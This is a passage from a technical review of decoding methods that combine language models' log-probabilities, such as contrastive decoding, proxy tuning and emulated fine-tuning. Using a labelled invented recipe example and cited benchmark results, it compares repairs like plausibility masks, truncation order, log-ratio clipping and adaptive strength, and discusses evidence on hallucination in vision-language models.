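Tuning has made "quinoa" ten times as likely, as intended, but it has also had the side effect of making "Ltd" 100,000 times as likely. Multiplying the strong model's probability by this ratio gives "Ltd" a weight of 1, while the other four tokens have a total weight of 1.07, so the program writes "Ltd" almost half the time. A good repair should come close to the figures the combination would give without the side effect, which are 44.9 per cent for "flour", 23.2 for "sugar", 13.1 for "milk" and 18.7 for "quinoa".

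### The plausibility mask

The mask in contrastive decoding keeps a token only if the strong model gives it at least α times the probability of its top token:

$$V_\alpha = \{\,w : p_S(w) \ge \alpha \max_v p_S(v)\,\}.$$

Every token below the cutoff gets a score of minus infinity. Li and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout. In the example the top token has a probability of 0.60, so the cutoff is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06. The mask removes "Ltd", but it also removes "quinoa". This leaves "flour" with 55 per cent, "sugar" with 29 and "milk" with 16.

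O'Brien and Lewis apply the same rule directly to logits. They keep a token if its logit is within −log α of the highest logit (2.3 nats for α = 0.1). Both versions keep the same tokens because the rule compares tokens within a single model, so the softmax's normalizing constant cancels. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses this mask with the same two-model formula.

The mask adapts to the strong model's confidence. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the top token. All the other tokens together have $1-p_1$, so none of them can reach the cutoff if $1-p_1 < \alpha p_1$, which rearranges to

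$$p_1 > \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.1, if the top token's probability is above 0.909, truncation removes every other token and the arithmetic has no effect, whatever the log-ratios are. This also solves contrastive decoding's problem with easy predictions such as the second half of "unicorn".

Below the limit, the same reasoning gives a maximum number of candidates. Each token other than the top one needs a probability of at least $\alpha p_1$, so at most $1+(1-p_1)/(\alpha p_1)$ tokens can remain. With α = 0.1, at most 7 tokens remain when the top probability is 0.6, and at most 91 when it is 0.1. Even in the second case, the mask excludes nearly all of a 50,000-token vocabulary.

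The mask helps because the models' errors are usually smaller for fairly likely tokens, but it doesn't limit the ratio itself. A token that only just passes is 2.3 nats behind the top token, so at λ = 1 a log-ratio advantage of 2.3 nats is enough to put it in the lead.

In 2025, Mu and colleagues added the mask to classifier-free guidance, also with α = 0.1, to avoid sampling tokens that the model itself considers implausible, and found modest gains. The gains may have been modest because both predictions come from the same network, with and without the system prompt, so many of their errors on low-probability tokens should already cancel.

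### Truncating before or after the combination

DExperts restricts the candidates with top-p filtering or with top-k filtering, which keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Liu and colleagues apply one of these rules to the strong model first, and add the log-ratio afterwards:

$$s(w) = \begin{cases} \log p_S(w) + \lambda\, r(w) & \text{if } w \text{ is in the strong model's top-}k \text{ or top-}p \text{ set,}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

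where *r* is the log-ratio. They then sample from the result without further truncation. The guide and the reference can reorder the candidates, but cannot bring back a token that the strong model's own distribution has excluded.

In the detoxification experiments, *p* was 0.9. In the recipe example, the probabilities of "flour" and "sugar" already add up to 0.91, so these are the only candidates, with probabilities of 66 and 34 per cent.

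If we truncate after the combination instead, the most probable token is "Ltd", followed by "flour", "sugar" and "quinoa", and these four add up to 93 per cent. Top-p at 0.9 therefore keeps "Ltd" and removes "milk", the least probable token left. Renormalising raises "Ltd" from 48 to 52 per cent. Truncation relies on good tokens having high probability, but by this stage a false positive has high probability too.

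Truncation should come before reweighting, and sometimes an outside restriction forces that order. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they could reweight only those, which amounts to top-k truncation of the strong model with *k* = 100. The average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations still fell from 0.53 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1.

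The order of temperature and truncation also matters. Dividing logits by a temperature *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so a mask with threshold α computed afterwards keeps the same tokens as a mask with threshold α*ᵀ* computed before. At *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.01. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in single models and reported that at temperatures above 2, more than 90 per cent of what common truncation rules let through was noise.

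An alternative method truncates the sorted logits at a sharp drop. It divides the gap between each token's logit and the next by the token's rank and by the full range of the logits, then cuts where the result is largest. Changing the temperature scales the gaps and the range equally, so the cut stays in the same place.

For the strong model in the recipe example, the largest weighted drop comes between "quinoa" and "Ltd". Cutting there removes only the bad token and restores the intended distribution. Applied after the combination, the same rule would keep only "Ltd", because "Ltd" is then the top token and the largest weighted drop comes right after it. Real vocabularies rarely have such a clear gap. If logits fell smoothly with the logarithm of rank, the largest weighted drop would always come after the first token, and only that token would remain.

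### Setting the ratio to 1

The filter in emulated fine-tuning removes no tokens. It starts from the grouping in which the small tuned model is the base and the ratio of the large to the small untuned model adds the effect of scale. Mitchell and colleagues use this ratio only for tokens in the small tuned model's top-p set:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto p_G(w)\,u(w), \qquad u(w) = \begin{cases} p_S(w)/p_R(w) & \text{if } w \text{ is in the guide's top-}p \text{ set,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

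Tokens outside the set keep the guide's probability, apart from the final normalisation. With *p* = 0.95, the set contains every token in the example except "Ltd", whose weight drops from 1 to 10⁻⁵. The other four weights don't change, so the result is almost exactly the intended distribution. With *p* = 0.8, the set also excludes "quinoa", whose probability falls from 18.7 to 10.3 per cent.

This filter uses the guide's probabilities to decide which tokens to keep, while the mask uses the strong model's. That suits the example, because the tuning was meant to promote "quinoa", which is already plausible under the guide. But the filter can't correct the guide's own errors. If preference tuning had pushed a meaningless token to the top of the guide's predictions, as happened with "textt", that token would be in the top-p set, and only the strong model's low probability could keep it from being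 chosen.

The program has to compute this ratio from log-probabilities. With raw logits, the constants that normally cancel in the final softmax would shift all the tokens inside the set up or down relative to the rest. Clipping also requires log-probabilities. If the constants differ by 1 nat, a program that clips the difference in logits to between −2 and 2 is clipping the log-ratio to between −3 and 1 or between −1 and 3, depending on the sign of the difference between the constants.

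### Clipping the log-ratio

Clipping keeps every token available and caps the size of the correction. The score becomes

$$s(w) = \log p_S(w) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(r(w), -c, c\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any value above *c* with *c* and any value below −*c* with −*c*. For two tokens *a* and *b*, steering changes the logarithm of their odds by λ times the difference between their clipped log-ratios. That difference is at most 2*c*, so

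$$e^{-2\lambda c} \;\le\; \frac{\tilde p(a)/\tilde p(b)}{p_S(a)/p_S(b)} \;\le\; e^{2\lambda c}.$$

With λ = 1 and *c* = 2, the odds can change by a factor of at most *e*⁴, or about 55. In the example, clipping lowers the log-ratio of "Ltd" from 11.5 to 2, and its probability is then 0.007 per cent. "Quinoa" has a log-ratio of 2.3, slightly over the limit, so it gets 14.5 per cent instead of the intended 18.7.

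The bound applies to each pair of tokens, but a real vocabulary has thousands of unlikely tokens. If every tail token were at the upper limit and every other token at the lower one, the tail's total probability would grow from 2 per cent to 53 per cent.

Random errors do much less damage than this worst case. If the log-ratios in the tail are again pure noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats, clipping at 2 nats roughly halves their variance. At λ = 1, the tail's expected weight grows by a factor of 2.4, compared with 7.4 without clipping, and its share of the probability rises from 2 to about 5 per cent instead of 13. At λ = 2, the factor is about 13 instead of 3,000, but the tail still ends up with about a fifth of the probability. Because the limit applies before multiplication by λ, a program that uses a large λ should reduce *c* in proportion or clip λ*r* instead.

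### What clipping costs in accuracy

Clipping reduces variance by introducing bias. The log-ratio of 2.3 for "quinoa" was correct, and clipping replaced it with a value that is too small. The bias is much larger when the tuned model has learned to write something the strong model almost never would, such as the four hash signs before the answer in the proxy-tuning experiment. If the strong model gave them a probability of one in a million, an adjustment clipped at 2 nats could raise it to at most about 55 in a million.

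Statisticians have long made the same trade in importance sampling. Ionides (2008) caps the weights, which makes the method less sensitive to the choice of sampling distribution and reduces its mean squared error. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) explains that the estimate has no bias without a cap but its variance can be infinite, and that a cap of zero always gives an estimate of zero. In a decoder, setting *c* to infinity gives back the full arithmetic. Setting *c* to 0 gives the strong model alone, which is much more useful than an estimate of zero.

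In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often clip the log-ratio between the model in training and its starting point, because a few extreme values can destabilise the estimated penalty for diverging from that starting point. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how clipping affects the accuracy of the training objective. Their upper bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to the clipping threshold. Clipping also introduces a bias of at most β (the penalty per nat of divergence) times the average amount by which log-ratios exceed the threshold. Collecting more data does not reduce this bias.

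Minimising the sum of the two gives a rule for choosing the threshold. With *n* prompts and *K* responses to each, and a permitted failure probability of δ, the best threshold clips a fraction

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

of the log-ratios, the ones with the largest absolute values. For four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 14 per cent. With 10,000 prompts it falls to 4 per cent, because a larger sample already averages out more of the noise.

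A decoder can't use this rule to choose *c*, because the decoder's noise comes from fixed errors in the models. Running the same models again reproduces those errors, so no larger sample would justify relaxing the limit. One could instead set *c* from the log-ratios of likely tokens, where the errors are smaller, but tuning can have larger real effects on unlikely tokens, and that limit could clip them.

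The relative density ratio of Yamada and colleagues is a smoother alternative. In logit arithmetic, it would replace the reference's probability with $\kappa p_G + (1-\kappa)p_R$, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1/κ. At κ = 0.1, the ratio for "Ltd" drops from 100,000 to 10, and the ratio for "quinoa" drops from 10 to 5.3.

The relative ratio changes moderate values that clipping at 2 nats would leave alone. It also has no useful lower limit, so if the reference greatly overestimates a good token, the ratio can come close to zero and suppress that token.

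Yamada and colleagues give another reason to bound the ratio when estimating it directly from samples. Their limit on the estimation error grows with the ratio's highest value. For two bell curves with the same centre, that value is infinite if the curve in the denominator is narrower. In their illustrations with 300 samples from each distribution, the estimates generally improved as κ increased. Logit arithmetic benefits only from the bound itself, because nobody trains its two models to estimate the relative ratio.

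A better repair would shrink each log-ratio according to its uncertainty. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) does this for a simpler kind of steering, which scores tokens by how much more often they occur in one collection of texts than in another. It divides each token's log-odds by their standard error, which lowers the scores of rare tokens, and changes the logits only within a top-k set. The standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the two counts. A token that occurs four times in one collection and once in the other has a log-ratio of 1.4 and a standard error of 1.1, so its score is about 1.2. With 4,000 and 1,000 occurrences, the log-ratio is the same but the score is 39. A language model's tail probabilities don't come with such counts, so a decoder has no equivalent standard error to determine which log-ratios to shrink.

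### Reducing the strength

The simplest repair is a smaller λ. In the example, "Ltd" overtakes "flour" when λ reaches 0.94. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the probability of "Ltd" to 0.3 per cent, but it also reduces that of "quinoa" to 6.5 per cent. A 0.3 per cent probability is harmless if the program always picks the top token, but if it samples, the risk adds up over a long text.

O'Brien and Lewis tested several strengths on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used untuned Llama models as experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

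| Strength λ | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The largest expert did worse at a strength of 1 than with no contrast. O'Brien and Lewis note that a high strength is especially harmful when the models differ greatly in size. Their standard setup included the mask with α = 0.1, so the decline probably reflects excessive contrast among plausible tokens rather than noise in the deep tail. They also found that α made little difference when the strength λ was below 1. This fits the theory, since at low strengths few tail tokens can overtake the top token even without a mask.

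### Flattening the reference

Raising the reference's temperature to τ divides its log-probabilities by τ, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, so the reference's weight in the sum changes from −λ to −λ/τ. This shrinks the large negative log-probabilities that create false positives. It also raises the sum of the two models' weights from 1 to 1 + λ − λ/τ.

With τ = 2 and λ = 1, the net weight in the example is 1.5. "Ltd" gets 0.002 per cent, but "quinoa" rises only from 2 per cent before steering to 3.6 per cent. At very high temperatures the reference becomes uniform, and subtracting it does not change the ranking.

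Li and colleagues varied the amateur's temperature with the mask in place and found that values from 0.5 to 1.5 worked well. Large values made the text repetitive because the amateur no longer penalised repetition. They used 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT, a family of models from Meta. They chose these values to control which habits the contrast would penalise, and the mask already handled the tail. A temperature of 0.5 makes tail noise worse because it doubles the weight of the amateur's errors.

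### Adapting the strength to each position

A decoder can also vary the strength from token to token. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, do this in models that pass their hidden state through the same block of layers several times. Their method, LoopCD, treats the prediction after the last pass as the strong model and the prediction after the first as the reference. At each position it sets

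$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\,[\,1-(p_1-p_2)\,],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the strong model's two highest probabilities. When the top two tokens are equally likely, the strength is at its maximum. When one token is nearly certain, the strength is close to zero.

Their results support steering mainly at uncertain positions. On a multiple-choice science test, steering at a fixed strength of 0.5 raised four models' accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points on the fifth of the questions where they were least confident, but by at most 0.4 points on the fifth where they were most confident.

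It is less clear whether adaptive strengths work better than fixed ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, had an accuracy of 61.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. A fixed strength raised this to 70.6 per cent and an adaptive one to 73.3. On the 2025 competition, a fixed strength raised accuracy from 49.6 per cent to 58.3 and an adaptive one to 56.9. The 2024 test has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

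In text generation, LoopCD with a fixed strength worked best at 0.2 to 0.3, while the adaptive version still improved results with maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0. This is partly because the adaptive strength rarely reaches its maximum. For example, if the top two probabilities differ by 0.8, a maximum of 1.0 gives an actual strength of 0.2.

The adaptive rule only partly protects against tail noise, because it applies the same strength to every token at a given position. In the recipe example, the top two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.31, so with a maximum strength of 1 the rule sets the strength to 0.71, and "Ltd" still gets a probability of 3.4 per cent. If the top two were 0.95 and 0.03, the strength would be 0.08, and the log-ratio of 11.5 would add only 0.9 nats to the score of "Ltd". The protection is therefore weakest when the model is uncertain, which is often when the tail holds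 the most probability.

### The repairs side by side

The table gives the probability of each token in per cent after every repair. Strength is 1 unless the row says otherwise.

| Repair | flour | sugar | milk | quinoa | Ltd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model without steering | 60 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Steering without repair | 23.2 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 48.4 |
| Mask, α = 0.1 | 55.3 | 28.6 | 16.1 | 0 | 0 |
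| Top-p 0.9 before combining | 65.9 | 34.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 after combining | 24.9 | 12.9 | 0 | 10.4 | 51.9 |
| Ratio set to 1 outside the guide's top-p 0.95 | 44.9 | 23.2 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 0.001 |
| Clipping, c = 2 | 47.3 | 24.4 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 0.007 |
| Relative ratio, κ = 0.1 | 50.2 | 25.9 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.01 |
| λ = 0.5 | 54.8 | 28.3 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Reference temperature 2 | 60.8 | 28.1 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 0.002 |
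| Adaptive λ, maximum 1 | 49.8 | 25.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 3.4 |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers. The guide's filter does best here because the guide was right about "quinoa" and gave "Ltd" a low probability. Clipping does well because the useful log-ratio happened to be close to the limit. A decoder can combine repairs, for example by masking the deep tail with a small α and clipping to limit the remaining errors. With α = 0.01 and *c* = 2, the example would keep "quinoa" at 14.5 per cent and remove "Ltd".

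### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues prove a guarantee for truncation, but it applies to a single model's distribution. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of the next token and $\hat p$ the model's. Suppose the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, so that $\hat p(w) \ge e^{-\delta}p^*(w)$ for every token. If token *i* has a true probability of zero, the true probabilities of all the others add up to one, and summing the inequality over them gives

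$$1-\hat p(i) \ge e^{-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p(i) \le 1-e^{-\delta}.$$

A program that keeps only tokens with a probability above $1-e^{-\delta}$ therefore never picks a truly impossible token, but it may also discard many possible ones. The threshold is about 1 per cent for δ = 0.01 and about 9.5 per cent for δ = 0.1.

As stated, the condition can require a very high threshold. If the model underestimated a single rare token by 10 nats, δ would be 10 and the threshold would exceed 0.9999. But the argument also works under a weaker condition. Any probability the model gives an impossible token must be missing from other tokens, so it can't exceed the total shortfall on those tokens. A rare token adds at most its own true probability to that total, however badly the model underestimates it.

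A fixed threshold also can't correct the order of tokens. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose a test based on the softmax bottleneck. It checks whether any distribution that gives a token zero probability would have led a perfectly trained model to the same prediction. If none would, the token must be possible, even if its predicted probability is low. In pilot experiments, combining this test with a threshold outperformed ordinary truncation for open-ended text at settings close to greedy decoding.

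Neither result concerns the accuracy of a ratio. A token that passes the threshold has a true probability above zero, but the model's estimate could still be far from it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the reference model. If the strong model gives a plausible token 0.07, and the reference model gives it 10⁻⁶ when the correct value is 0.07, the token passes any reasonable mask with an error of 11 nats in its log-ratio.

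Certifying a ratio would require limits on the error of both models. If neither the guide nor the reference underestimated any log-probability by more than 0.01 nats, the log-ratio of a token with probability 0.07 under the guide could be too high by at most 0.16 nats. But contrastive decoding uses a small amateur because its predictions are worse, so there's little reason to expect such accuracy from it. The combined distribution is also meant to depart from the true next-token distribution, so a guarantee about which tokens are truly possible doesn't show that the steered probabilities are right.

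## What do the repairs cost, and how much of the gain is theirs?

The plausibility mask keeps absurd tokens out of the text, but it also removes some good ones and doesn't correct the scores of the tokens that remain. It also makes sampling less random, which can by itself improve a model's benchmark results. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to subtracting a second model may therefore come from the mask.

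### Contrast as extrapolation

Some of contrastive decoding's mistakes come from extending a real trend too far rather than from noise. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove that the method computes the logits of a larger, hypothetical model under two assumptions. The first is that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. The second is that the amateur's temperature *T* is above 1, so its logits count for less than the expert's.

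Let the logit of token *w* in a model with *N* parameters be $a_w + b_w \log N$. If the expert has $N_S$ parameters and the amateur $N_R$, their logits combine to

$$\ell_S(w) - \frac{1}{T}\,\ell_R(w) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{T}\Big)\big[a_w + b_w \log N_H\big], \qquad \log N_H = \log N_S + \frac{\log N_S - \log N_R}{T-1}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the logit of a hypothetical model with $N_H$ parameters, and the factor in front of it only changes the sampling temperature. The line has to hold only for the differences between token logits, because the softmax cancels any term added equally to all of them.

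In the two-model form with a net weight of one, the strength λ equals $1/(T-1)$ and sets how far the line extends beyond the strong model, as a multiple of the distance between the two models. For the 65-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and Lewis used, a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters, and a strength of 1 corresponds to 2.8 trillion. But at a strength of 1 the combination solved fewer maths problems than the 65-billion model alone, so the extrapolation can't be accurate that far out.

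The theorem suggests why the two models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different texts, extrapolating from their logits also exaggerates the difference between those texts. In Chang and colleagues' example, an amateur that mentions Biden much more often than the expert does would make the combination favour Trump, even where that is false. The theorem doesn't cover temperatures of 1 or below, such as the 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for GPT-2.

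### How an obvious answer can lose

Chang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a question whose clues point to bees. The small and large models both rank "Bees" first, but only the large one also gives a noticeable probability to "Invertebrates", which is less accurate because many invertebrates can't fly. Contrastive decoding penalises "Bees" because the small model also gives it a high probability, so "Invertebrates" ends up ranked first. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness".

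For example, suppose the small model gives "Bees" a probability of 0.5 and "Invertebrates" 0.001, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.08. The ratios of large to small are 1.2 and 80, so "Invertebrates" becomes more likely than "Bees" once the strength exceeds about 0.48. At a strength of 1, it is almost nine times as likely.

The mask doesn't remove "Invertebrates" here, because with α = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.06 and the token's probability is above that. Raising α to 0.14 would remove it, along with every other token less than about a seventh as likely as the top one. Chang and colleagues point out that strict thresholds leave the text with little diversity.

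Both models' probabilities could be accurate in this example, unlike the amateur's tiny probability for "Net-Message". The mistake is assuming that a factor of 80 will repeat with the next increase in size. It can't, because 80 times 0.08 is 6.4, and no probability exceeds 1.

O'Brien and Lewis found losses that are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With the mask on and a strength of 0.5, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell for all four sizes of expert, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent.

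### Extrapolating probabilities instead of logits

Chang and colleagues propose a repair called asymptotic probability decoding. It estimates the probability each token would have in an infinitely large model, using models of several sizes. For a token whose probability falls with size, they fit the curve

$$p(s) = p_\infty + a\,e^{-\max(0,\;b(s-d))},$$

where *s* is the logarithm of model size, *a*, *b* and *d* are positive, and $p_\infty$ is the value at which the curve levels off. If the probability rises with size, they fit the same curve to one minus the probability.

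Working with probabilities keeps a tiny denominator from dominating. In the invented example, the probability of "Bees" rises by 0.1 between the two models and that of "Invertebrates" by 0.079. If both rose by the same amounts again, "Bees" would still lead, 0.70 to 0.16.

Running a family of models at every step would be too slow, so the method fine-tunes the amateur instead. During training, a small neural network fits a curve to the observed probabilities. The curve must level off at the value the combination currently predicts, and if no such curve fits well, the training adjusts the amateur. Other penalties discourage overestimates and keep the amateur's logits close to their original values. After training, the program subtracts the new amateur's logits as usual, with no extra computation.

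The table shows the perplexity of the correct answers on five question-answering tests. Lower is better.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | With contrastive decoding | With the new method | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| QASC, with relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
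| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The two QASC rows support the diagnosis. When the prompt included facts that made the questions easier, contrastive decoding barely improved on the plain model, while the new method improved on it a lot. Without those facts, the two methods were about equal. Accuracy differed less. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, it was 67.1 per cent with contrastive decoding and 68.5 per cent with the new method.

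The curves may not account for all of the gain. When Chang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and fitted curves directly during decoding, perplexity on CommonsenseQA was 8.25, close to that of the plain model, so fine-tuning the amateur must contribute something too. On the other hand, fitting the curves to logits instead of probabilities made generated text less factual, as their theory predicts. The question-answering tests included only questions whose correct answer was among the strong model's 20 most likely tokens, so they don't measure performance in the deep tail.

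In open-ended writing with OPT 6.7B, the new method reduced the share of named entities that did not appear on the relevant Wikipedia pages from 38.2 to 34.1 per cent. Diversity rose slightly, but the share of continuations with severe repetition also rose, from 0.8 to 3.4 per cent.

### Good tokens that truncation removes

People often choose words that a truncated sampler could never produce. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran 5,261 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text through five open models and checked at each position whether the writer's actual next token would have survived truncation. Common settings excluded 8 to 18 per cent of these tokens. The table comes from a second analysis of the same texts, which also recorded the average number of tokens each rule kept.

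| Rule | Human tokens excluded (%) | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most probable tokens | 18.8 | 10 |
| 50 most probable tokens | 8.1 | 50 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 8.8 | 86 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 4.7 | 211 |
| Probability of at least 0.0009 | 6.7 | 44 |
| Probability of at least 0.0003 | 4.2 | 91 |

A fixed minimum probability excluded fewer of the tokens that human writers chose than top-p did, with a similar number of candidates. It keeps more tokens where many continuations are plausible, which is where a writer's choice is hardest to predict.

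The comparison doesn't include contrastive decoding's mask, but it does give a lower limit on the share of human tokens the mask would exclude. With α = 0.1, the mask's cutoff is above 0.0009 whenever the top token's probability is above 0.009, which it almost always is. The mask is then stricter than the fifth rule in the table, so it would exclude at least about 6.7 per cent of the human tokens, or about 17 in a passage of 256.

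Excluding a token does not always matter, because another good word may remain. But in a separate analysis with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words. Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise machine-written text using only its predictability and the variety of its word sequences. On average, the classifiers ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one about 97 per cent of the time.

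In the same study, writers chose tokens from the discarded region about as often as the models predicted. For example, the models gave the 10 most probable tokens 82 per cent of the probability on average, and writers chose other tokens 18.8 per cent of the time. The models therefore seem to get the total probability of the tail roughly right, although individual tail probabilities could still be far off.

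For steering, a repair does the most harm when it removes a token that the guide was tuned to produce, such as the four hash signs that proxy tuning placed before nearly every maths answer. If the strong model had given this marker a probability of one in a million and its favourite token 0.6, the marker would have needed a log-ratio advantage of 13.3 nats at strength 1 to overtake the favourite. That is more than the 10.5 nats that "Net-Message" gained by mistake, so any cap on the log-ratio low enough to remove the error would also have removed the marker.

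A mask based on the strong model's probabilities would have removed the marker. Emulated fine-tuning's filter, which uses the guide's probabilities, would probably have kept it, because the guide had learned the format. The same problem arises when a mask blocks the first word of a refusal. Overall, proxy tuning's changes helped greatly in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 53.9 per cent of the maths problems, compared with 9.6 per cent without steering.

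### When the mask does the work

A mask alone doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, because the top token always passes. For sampling, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* argues that the mask explains much of contrastive decoding's apparent success in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

These methods run one model on both the original input and a degraded copy, then subtract the second set of predictions from the first. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention. The methods are meant to suppress objects that the model names because of learned associations rather than the image.

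In one example, the model has to say whether an image contains a mobile phone. It assigns a probability of 91.2 per cent to "No", which is correct, and 8.8 per cent to "Yes", so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1 the cutoff is 9.12 per cent, so the mask removes "Yes" and sampling always gives the correct answer.

To measure this effect, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* applied the mask without any contrast to three models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, the mask alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points over plain sampling. The full methods include the mask, and of these VCD gained 2.0 points, SID 1.2 and ICD 0.9. The mask could therefore account for all of the gain from SID and ICD, and about 70 per cent of the gain from VCD.

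Another control used greedy decoding, which removes the mask from the comparison. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model answered "Yes" to 39.2 per cent of one set of questions, although "Yes" was correct for half of them. VCD raised its accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent, mainly by changing "No" answers to "Yes". Choosing "Yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities gave a higher accuracy, 89.6 per cent. Where the model already answered "Yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

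*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* extends the criticism to image captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the image. All the masks use α = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with mask | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
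| Mask and VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Mask and SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In five of six comparisons, adding the contrast to the mask made the captions worse. Greedy decoding was best for every model.

The same paper kept the mask but replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. For LLaVA, 51.4 per cent of captions contained an error when the noise was matched to VCD, and 51.5 per cent when it was matched to SID. The test used 500 images, so differences of two points could easily be chance, but the contrast clearly did no better than noise. The noise had standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.85 nats, so errors of that size apparently do little harm among tokens that pass a mask.

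### Measuring the contrast without the mask

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *CONCOR* that the mask distorts these comparisons, but find that some contrasts help without it. They showed models 2,000 images and asked which of five objects was present, then compared the logits before any filtering. For each question, they calculated whether the subtraction favoured the correct object over the wrong ones on average. They also tested AvisC, whose reference keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which was 71.1 per cent accurate without contrast.

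| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the right answer (%) | Accuracy at λ = 1 (%) | Accuracy at λ = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

Higher strength helped the two methods that almost always pushed in the right direction and hurt the other two. SID made large corrections, but some of its mistakes were also large. At a strength of 1, it corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 correct ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong.

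These gains don't fully resolve the critics' objections, because all the accuracies were measured by sampling at temperature 1. A contrast that made the distribution more peaked would raise accuracy just as a mask does, and a comparison with greedy decoding would reveal this. The benefit also varied between models. ICD lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP model from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent, while AvisC improved all four models tested.

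Improving the choice of a single token doesn't always improve the whole text. AvisC did well on single answers, but when LLaVA wrote full descriptions, AvisC raised the share containing hallucinations from 46.4 to 48.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that the wording these methods produce can make later errors more likely. They and the critics both found that VCD helps little, but they disagree about ICD and SID. Neither critical paper tested AvisC.

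### Evidence from text models

The evidence for contrast is stronger in text models, where several experiments showed gains that a mask can't explain. O'Brien and Lewis tested the mask without subtraction on maths problems. It helped when they sampled one solution per problem, but not when they sampled many and took the most common answer. Voting already cancels many random sampling errors, so the mask has little left to fix. With 20 solutions per problem, the full method still raised the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.0 to 74.0 per cent. Its gains over greedy decoding, reported above, must also come from the contrast.

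In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) describe a method with the same name and basic idea as the one by Liu, Zheng and colleagues. With the mask at α = 0.1, subtracting an early pass from the last one beat greedy decoding for both models on all five tests of maths, programming and everyday reasoning, by an average of 2.7 points. As a control, they kept the mask but replaced the early pass with the final pass plus random noise, and the average gain was only 0.2 points.

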